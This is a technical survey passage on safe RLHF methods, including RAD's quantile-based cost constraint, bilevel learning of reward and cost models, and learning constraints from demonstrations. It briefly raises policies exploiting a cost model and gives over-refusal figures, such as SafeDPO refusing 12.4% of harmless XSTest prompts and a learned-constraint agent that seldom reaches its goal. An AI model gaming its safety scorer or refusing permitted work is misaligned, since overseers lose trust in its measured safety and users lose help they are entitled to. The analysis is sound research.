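*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, March 2026) constrains the distribution of costs, using a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

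Sort a policy's responses from least to most harmful, and let Q_π(q) be the cost of the response a fraction q of the way along. Q_π(0.9), for example, is the cost that 10% of responses exceed. A policy's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference policy's if Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q. RAD's constraint is a relaxed version of this:

∫ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1, κ is the required improvement and the weights w(q) average to one. Equal weights treat all responses alike. Putting all the weight on q above 0.9 targets the average cost of the worst 10% of responses, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

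With equal weights, this constraint is looser than a budget on the average because it counts only the positions at which the new policy is safer, not those at which it is more harmful. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses have a cost of −2 and half have a cost of 2, while half of the new policy's have a cost of −22 and half have a cost of 10. The safer half improves by 20 points, so the integral is 10 and meets a requirement of κ = 10, even though the cost of the harmful half rises from 2 to 10. The average cost falls only from 0 to −6, so the new policy would not meet an average budget of −10.

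Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk falls by at least κ minus the total worsening, which they call reverse violations. In the example, the guaranteed reduction is 10 − 4 = 6. The risk is guaranteed to fall by at least κ only if the reverse violations vanish, and they write that this typically happens as training converges. A developer could ensure this by adding a second constraint that sets the worsening to zero.

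To train the policy, RAD samples responses, estimates the cost at a series of positions q, and computes how the integral changes with each of those costs. It uses a smoothed version of the integral so that these derivatives exist. A response then receives a bonus, multiplied by λ, for each estimated cost that its own cost matches or falls below. The multiplier λ rises while the constraint is unmet.

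Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10 and compared RAD with Safe RLHF at an average budget of −10. These requirements were about the same because the reference policy's average cost was near zero. The cost model classified 55% of the reference policy's responses and 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe. The table gives the results for RAD, averaged over three runs. HarmBench is a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful.

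| RAD weighting | Rated safe | HarmBench against Safe RLHF, wins–losses | Reward compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38%–40% | Similar |
| Rising linearly with q | 94% | 34%–29% | Lower |
| Power | 96% | 30%–21% | Similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28%–20% | Similar |
| Wang | 96% | 25%–26% | Similar |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 29%–25% | Lower |
| Near the 90th percentile | 88% | 40%–32% | Lower |

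Equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected from a constraint no stricter than an average. Weightings that emphasize harmful responses mostly did better, though their leads on HarmBench were modest and some varied widely between runs. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst 10% of responses, which is the tradeoff it was designed for. RAD used REINFORCE while Safe RLHF used PPO, so the training algorithm may again explain part of the difference.

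### What the guarantees take as given

HC-RLHF, RePO, Certifiable Safe RLHF and RAD all use a cost model to define "safe". Testing on held-out prompts, as HC-RLHF does, can show that a policy has overfitted to its training prompts, but not that it has learned to exploit the cost model, because the same model scores both sets. If the upper bound on average cost is −0.2 but the cost model underestimates the harm of the policy's responses by 0.5 on average, the true average may be as high as 0.3. Using more held-out prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

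HC-RLHF and RAD also train the cost model on comparisons alone, which leaves its zero point undetermined. In the HC-RLHF paper, Chittepu and colleagues say Safe RLHF's safety-label terms artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses, and they leave these terms out. Without them, a budget of zero and a claim that 99% of responses are safe both depend on an arbitrary zero point. This affects RAD less because it compares the policy with a reference, but each prompt's undetermined constant can still change the order of responses across prompts, and therefore the cost at each position q.

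SafeDPO has no cost model and uses the safety labels directly. Its policy still has to generalize from the labeled pairs to new responses, and no theorem covers that generalization.

The guarantees also assume that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common and users may rephrase them to avoid detection, but leave this to future work. In the RAD paper, Chittepu and colleagues add a test on unfamiliar prompts and a separate judge. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that 2,500 examples cannot cover every kind of unsafe request and that new jailbreaks may defeat their model. Kim and colleagues note that they evaluated mainly on one dataset. These tests and caveats offer evidence or limit the results, but they do not extend the guarantees.

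A developer could remove the cost model from HC-RLHF's final test by having people label the responses. If they found no harmful response among 300, the developer could be 90% confident that people would judge fewer than 0.8% of responses harmful on prompts like those in the test. If they found none among 4,000, the limit would fall to 0.06%.

### The price in helpfulness

Kim and colleagues measure the downside of a stricter rule most clearly. They used XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that look harmful, such as a question about killing a character in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

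| Method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO avoided 31 more harmful responses and refused 23 more harmless requests. The harmless prompts were deliberately confusing, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower. But ordinary use involves far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so even a small difference in refusals could affect many people.

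In Certifiable Safe RLHF, the trade-off between safety and reward depends on the penalty. With λ = 30, every response in one test fell in the safe range, but many useful ones received low rewards. With a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10, only about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts were safe. Three of RAD's weightings earned less reward than Safe RLHF, including the CVaR version, which had the highest share of safe responses.

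HC-RLHF showed no loss of reward, but it also changed the training algorithm, which may have hidden a loss. It can also fail to return a policy, and this becomes more likely as the safety set shrinks, because the upper bound moves further above the measured average. With a standard deviation of 5 and a budget of zero, a policy needs a measured average of about −0.10 or lower to pass with 4,000 prompts, and about −0.65 or lower with 100.

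## Learning reward and safety cost around a constrained policy

Safe RLHF and most of its successors fit the cost model before training the policy, so the cost model may have to score responses unlike any that labelers compared. PARL addressed the same problem for reward models. Saxena and Aggarwal combine the two approaches by fitting a reward model and a cost model together, using comparisons of the policy's responses. The policy is trained to maximize the learned reward while keeping the learned cost within a budget.

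### The two levels written out

Let ν be the parameters of the reward model and φ those of the cost model. The inner level is a constrained Markov decision process. For given ν and φ, it looks for the policy parameters θ that

maximize E[ Σ_h γ^h r_ν(s_h,a_h) ] subject to E[ Σ_h γ^h c_φ(s_h,a_h) ] ≤ d.

There is no KL penalty. At the outer level, the trained policy produces two trajectories of at most H steps each. Labelers choose the one they prefer, τ_w, over the other, τ_l. They also choose the more harmful one, τ₊, over the less harmful one, τ₋. With R_ν(τ) and C_φ(τ) as the undiscounted sums of reward and cost along a trajectory, the outer problem is to

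minimize over ν and φ: ½ E[ −log σ(R_ν(τ_w) − R_ν(τ_l)) ] + ½ E[ −log σ(C_φ(τ₊) − C_φ(τ₋)) ].

Both trajectories come from the policy trained with ν and φ, so both sets of parameters affect the loss through the data as well as the predictions. As in PARL, the outer level can lower its loss by steering the policy toward pairs that are easy to predict.

### How a budget breaks the hypergradient

PARL's hypergradient requires the derivative of the best policy with respect to the reward parameters. A budget constraint can make such a derivative undefined even when the inner problem has a single, well-behaved solution.

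Suppose the full answer in the earlier two-response example has a cost of κ instead of 1, with β = 1 and a budget of 0.5. While κ is below 0.684, the unrestricted policy meets the budget and gives the full answer 73% of the time, so small changes in κ have no effect. Above 0.684, the budget binds and the policy gives the full answer with probability 0.5/κ. The derivative of this probability with respect to κ jumps from 0 to −1.07 at κ = 0.684, and an algorithm that estimates costs from samples cannot determine which value applies near that point.

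The best policy can also change abruptly when κ changes slightly. Suppose a very limited network must either always answer or always refuse. Raising κ from 0.49 to 0.51 then switches the best policy from answering to refusing. Without a KL penalty, a policy that could mix the two would still answer 98% of the time at κ = 0.51. Ties can also leave more than one best policy when there is no KL penalty.

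Most earlier methods for constrained inner problems rule out such cases by requiring regularity conditions to hold for every choice the leader might make. One common condition is that the multiplier for a limit is positive whenever the follower's solution sits exactly on that limit. *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is a strong requirement by constructing problems that violate the conditions for some choice by the leader, even after any small change to the objective and the constraints.

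In the example above, the policy stays under its budget at low κ, and the budget binds at high κ. At some κ in between, the policy uses exactly its budget while the multiplier is still zero, which violates the condition. Slightly changing the reward or the budget moves this point but cannot remove it.

Requiring the conditions at almost every choice is a much weaker assumption. Jiang and colleagues show that a small random change to the objective and constraints makes this weaker version hold with probability one. However, the formulas for the hypergradient still become numerically unreliable near each remaining exception.

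### Differentiating the training run

Saxena and Aggarwal replace the exact best policy with an approximate response, the policy that a fixed training algorithm returns. They define the outer objective Φ as the expected outer loss of this policy. Φ exists whether or not the inner problem has a unique solution, because the algorithm always returns some policy.

The algorithm is a primal-dual method. It takes K policy steps, each in a direction that improves reward minus λ times cost, and uses N smaller steps to estimate each direction. After each policy step, it adjusts λ, keeping it between zero and a fixed cap. It returns the policy from one of the K steps, chosen at random.

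One could try to differentiate through all of these updates, but the chain is long and the limits on λ add more kinks. Saxena and Aggarwal instead give the algorithm randomized versions of the rewards and costs. Suppose every reward lies between −R and R. Whenever the algorithm asks for a reward r, a random draw B comes out as 1 with probability

½ + r/(4R)

and as −1 otherwise, and the algorithm receives 2RB in place of r. If R = 1 and r = 0.5, it receives 2 with probability 62.5% and −2 with probability 37.5%, which averages 0.5. Costs go through the same process.

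Once all the random draws in a run are fixed, so is the policy it returns. A small change in ν or φ changes only how likely each sequence of draws is. The product rule that gave PARL's response term therefore gives

∇Φ = E[ ∇G + (G − b) S ].

Here G is the outer loss of the returned policy, ∇G is its gradient with that policy held fixed, and b is any constant. S adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of all the draws. For a reward draw, that gradient is

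B ∇r / (2R + Br).

The denominator is always at least R, because each outcome of a draw has a probability of at least one quarter. If the probability formula used 2R instead of 4R, a reward at its limit would make one outcome impossible, and the gradient would be unbounded near that limit.

The method applies ordinary policy-gradient learning to a whole training run, treating the draws as actions. If a run produces a policy with a low outer loss, the update makes that run's draws more likely.

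Suppose a run consists of one draw with R = 1. It returns policy A, with an outer loss of 0.6, if the draw is 1, and policy B, with an outer loss of 0.4, if it is −1. The expected outer loss is

0.6(½ + r/4) + 0.4(½ − r/4) = 0.5 + 0.05r.

Its slope is 0.05 everywhere, even though the run jumps between two policies. At r = 0.5 with b = 0, the estimator gives 0.24 after a draw of 1 and −0.27 after a draw of −1, which average 0.05. With b = 0.5, the two values are 0.04 and 0.07. The average is the same, but the noise is much smaller.

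Saxena and Aggarwal set b to the outer loss of the starting policy. They estimate the difference G − b from outer-loss gradients at random points between the starting and final weights, so that their theory needs only gradient estimates. In preference training, this method would require people to compare responses from intermediate policies that nobody intends to use. A developer could instead estimate G and b directly from labeled pairs.

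### What the guarantee costs

Let δ be the accuracy of the inner level. Saxena and Aggarwal prove that the returned policy's expected reward falls short of the constrained optimum by at most a constant times δ, and that its expected cost exceeds the budget by at most another constant times δ. Both bounds also include an error from the limits of the policy network, which more samples do not remove. The cost bound holds on average over training runs, so a run that ends well over budget can be offset by one that ends well under it.

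The method needs Õ(δ⁻⁶ε⁻²) steps in the environment. If the accuracies δ and ε are equal, this becomes Õ(ε⁻⁸), so halving ε multiplies the number of steps by about 256. For the unconstrained problem, the bound in *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* grows only eightfold when ε is halved.

The exponent comes from the length of a training run, which is of order δ⁻². Longer runs make the gradient estimate noisier and make Φ change more sharply, which requires smaller outer steps. The noise and the sharpness are both proportional to the run's length. The outer level therefore needs about δ⁻⁴ε⁻² steps, each of which requires a full run.

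Extending the one-draw example to many draws shows why Φ becomes sharper. Suppose the run returns A if most draws are 1. Near r = 0, the probability of returning A rises by 0.25 per unit of r with one draw, by about 2 with 101 draws and by about 20 with 10,001. A more accurate algorithm approximates the jump in the exact problem more closely, so it provides less of the smoothing that makes the gradient usable.

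The number of human comparisons has the same ε⁻⁸ bound, because longer runs require labels from more intermediate policies. Estimating the losses directly would take a fixed number of labels per outer step and lower the bound on labels to Õ(ε⁻⁶), which still means 64 times as many labels when ε halves.

The constants are also large. With γ = 0.99, one estimate in the inner loop uses 500 random draws on average. A run with 100 policy steps and five smaller steps for each would use about 300,000 draws. If the rewards, the costs and their gradients are all at most 1 in size, the bound on the standard deviation of S is about 316. The outer gradient multiplies this noisy sum by the difference in outer loss. Saxena and Aggarwal report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well the estimator works in practice.

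Their assumptions are also demanding. One requires that every change to the policy's parameters alter its action probabilities at some minimum rate. The standard softmax table fails this requirement for the same reason it fails Zeng and colleagues' assumption. To show that their main assumptions about the policy can hold together, Saxena and Aggarwal construct a policy that ignores the state, which for a language model would mean giving the same mix of responses to every prompt. The network error they allow for in this example exceeds the largest possible loss of reward, so the guarantee is vacuous there.

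Φ depends on the training algorithm's step sizes and how long it runs. Saxena and Aggarwal note, for a different application, that the outer level can improve its objective without changing the exact constrained optimum. If a developer fitted the reward and cost models using short runs, then trained the final policy for much longer, the models might no longer suit the policy's behavior.

### The February version

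Saxena and Aggarwal posted the first version of the paper in February 2026 and replaced most of its method in November. The first version, called Constrained Bilevel Subgradient Optimization, penalized policies that earned too little reward or exceeded the budget. Its outer level could change the reward but not the constraint, and Saxena and Aggarwal left learning the constraint for future work.

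| | February | November |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cost | Fixed | Learned |
| Policy at the inner level | Minimizes a penalized objective | Returned by a fixed training algorithm |
| Unique inner solution | Required | Not required |
| What the guarantee covers | Gradient of a smoothed version of the penalized problem | Gradient of the returned policy's expected outer loss |
| Samples | Õ(ε⁻⁴) | Õ(ε⁻⁸) |
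| Increase when ε halves | 16 times | 256 times |

The November bound is worse, but it applies to a harder problem. The February guarantee was also less direct. Saxena and Aggarwal wrote that they knew of no relation, at the current parameters, between the smoothed gradient and the gradient of the penalized problem.

### A budget without a zero point

The outer loss of Saxena and Aggarwal uses only comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that fix the zero point of the cost in Safe RLHF. If the two trajectories in every pair have the same length, adding k to the cost of every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. But it raises the discounted total that counts against the budget by k/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, adding 0.01 per step raises that total by 1.

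Two features of the setup reduce the ambiguity. The two trajectories start independently, so labelers may compare responses to different prompts, which leaves one undetermined constant overall instead of one for each prompt. The trajectories may also differ in length, in which case k no longer cancels. The comparisons can then determine the constant if people judge harm by summing it over the steps, as the model assumes. Neither feature determines the constant for a language model that gives its whole response in one step.

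An undetermined constant may not stay at its initial value, because it changes how strict the budget is, which changes the policy and therefore the pairs that people compare. The outer level can adjust the constant to make those pairs easier to predict.

Suppose a prompt has a full answer with a cost of 1.1 and a refusal with a cost of −1.1. People prefer the full answer 90% of the time and also judge it more harmful 90% of the time. The developer sets a budget of −0.66, which allows the full answer at most 20% of the time. The policy reaches this limit because the full answer has the higher reward. If two responses are drawn independently, 32% of the pairs contain both answers, and the outer loss is 0.575.

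Subtracting 0.66 from both costs leaves the predictions unchanged, but the same budget now allows the full answer 50% of the time. Half of the pairs then contain both answers, and the outer loss falls to 0.509, the minimum in this example. The two-level method would therefore tend to loosen the safety limit until the policy gave the harmful answer half the time, whatever budget the developer had chosen. Fitting the cost model once and then training the policy would avoid this problem, although the zero point would still be arbitrary.

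Adding safe and unsafe labels to the outer loss would limit the shift, because the loss would penalize a shifted cost model for mispredicting how often labelers call each answer unsafe. It would not remove the shift entirely, because for small shifts this penalty grows with the square of the shift, while the gain from easier pairs grows linearly. It would be safer to fit the constant on a fixed set of labeled responses and exclude it from the outer updates.

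### Keeping some policy safe under every cost model

The constant also matters for the uniform Slater condition, the minimum safety margin discussed in the first section. If the outer level could add any constant to the cost, it could make every policy exceed the budget.

Saxena and Aggarwal suggest building the cost model from a fixed baseline cost plus a learned correction of at most *a* per step. Under the baseline cost, some policy must stay below the budget by the required margin plus *a*/(1 − γ), so that it keeps the required margin under every allowed correction. With γ = 0.99, corrections of up to 0.01 per step increase the margin needed under the baseline by 1.

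This construction would also limit the shift in the example above. With the original costs as the baseline and a = 0.1, the outer level could raise the share of full answers only from 20% to about 25%. Saxena and Aggarwal propose the construction to satisfy the Slater condition and do not discuss this use. The baseline would need its own meaningful zero point, perhaps from a cost model trained on safety labels.

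With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a margin of one point, the cap on λ must be at least 400. Saxena and Aggarwal note that raising the cap to improve safety may also increase the error from the policy network's limits.

### Methods for convex constraints

Outside reinforcement learning, researchers have found much faster methods by assuming more about the inner problem. *An Augmented Lagrangian Value Function Method for Lower-level Constrained Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Nie, Li and Wen, 2025) studies inner problems with convex constraints and noisy gradients. Earlier methods of this kind assumed exact gradients or linear constraints.

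Their method uses a value penalty like that of Shen and colleagues, but compares the follower only with responses that satisfy the constraints, and it adds a second penalty for violations. It estimates the lowest loss among the allowed responses by alternating between improving a trial response and adjusting the multipliers. A quadratic term keeps the multipliers from moving too far, which speeds up convergence. The method uses no second derivatives.

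With the penalty constants held fixed, the basic method needs Õ(ε⁻²) samples at each level. A second version, which reuses earlier gradient estimates to reduce noise, needs Õ(ε⁻¹·⁵) samples at the outer level and Õ(ε⁻²·⁵) at the inner level. Trading fewer outer samples for more inner ones could be worthwhile in preference training, where the outer samples are human comparisons and the inner ones are responses scored by a model.

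The method does not transfer directly to Saxena and Aggarwal's formulation. Nie and colleagues assume that the outer samples come from a fixed distribution, but in that formulation the policy generates them. The inner problem is also nonconvex in the neural network's weights.

### Inferring the limit from demonstrations

A developer may know the reward but not the safety rule. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates acceptable behavior and an algorithm looks for a constraint that explains it. Saxena and Aggarwal give this as another use of their framework. The reward stays fixed, the outer level adjusts the cost parameters φ, and the outer loss is

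−E_demo[ log π_θ(a|s) ],

where π_θ is the policy trained under the current constraint. The demonstrations are fixed, so the outer level cannot make its task easier by changing the data.

Suppose a full answer has a reward of 1 and a refusal has a reward of 0, yet the expert gives the full answer only half the time. A cost of 1 for the full answer and 0 for the refusal, with a budget of 0.5, explains this behavior, as do costs of 3 and 2 with a budget of 2.5. Both descriptions allow the same policies, so the zero point does not matter here. Demonstrations can show where the limit lies without showing the scores. Differences in score can be learned from comparisons, but these do not show the limit.

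This works only if the known reward is correct and the expert avoids rewarding actions because of a safety rule. If the expert avoids them out of habit, the algorithm would infer a rule that does not exist. If the reward is also unknown, an action the expert avoids may be forbidden or merely unrewarding.

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning both the reward and the safety costs from examples of good and bad behavior. The framework would also turn written rules, such as one against revealing private data, into cost functions. The policy would then maximize the learned reward under limits on the learned costs, with extra weight on the worst outcomes.

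Their experiment is much narrower. An agent moves through a 5 × 5 grid described in text and tries to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. After 100 training epochs, a second danger zone appears. The reward is given in advance, and the learned constraint is a predicted probability of violation for each move rather than a written rule. Training subtracts half of this probability from the reward, with no budget or adaptive multiplier.

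Chua and colleagues compared the learned constraint with a hand-coded constraint and with no constraint, using both a simple table and DistilBERT, a small language model. An episode succeeds if the agent reaches the goal within 50 steps without entering a danger zone. The violation figures can exceed one because the agent can enter danger zones several times per episode.

| Agent | Constraint | Success, one zone | Violations, one zone | Success, two zones | Violations, two zones |
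|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | None | 16.1% | 1.76 | 18.9% | 2.59 |
| Table | Learned | 20.5% | 0.83 | 23.1% | 1.52 |
| Table | Hand-coded | 21.4% | 1.10 | 21.2% | 1.86 |
| DistilBERT | None | 29.6% | 1.34 | 28.9% | 2.18 |
| DistilBERT | Learned | 20.0% | 0 | 20.0% | 0 |
| DistilBERT | Hand-coded | 90.0% | 0.08 | 90.0% | 0.04 |

With the learned constraint, DistilBERT never entered a danger zone but reached the goal only 20% of the time. An agent that stayed in its starting corner would also have no violations. The standard deviation across the ten trials was 0.4, as it would be if two trials always succeeded and eight always failed. The hand-coded constraint allowed 90% success with very few violations, so the low success rate was not due to the grid or the language model alone.

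Learning the constraint from bad examples may have made the agent too cautious. Every move in a trajectory that entered a danger zone counted as a violation, including harmless moves made beforehand, and in the tabular version some safe moves did end up with raised violation probabilities. The experiment also tested relearning more than generalization, because Chua and colleagues generated new demonstrations that accounted for the second danger zone.
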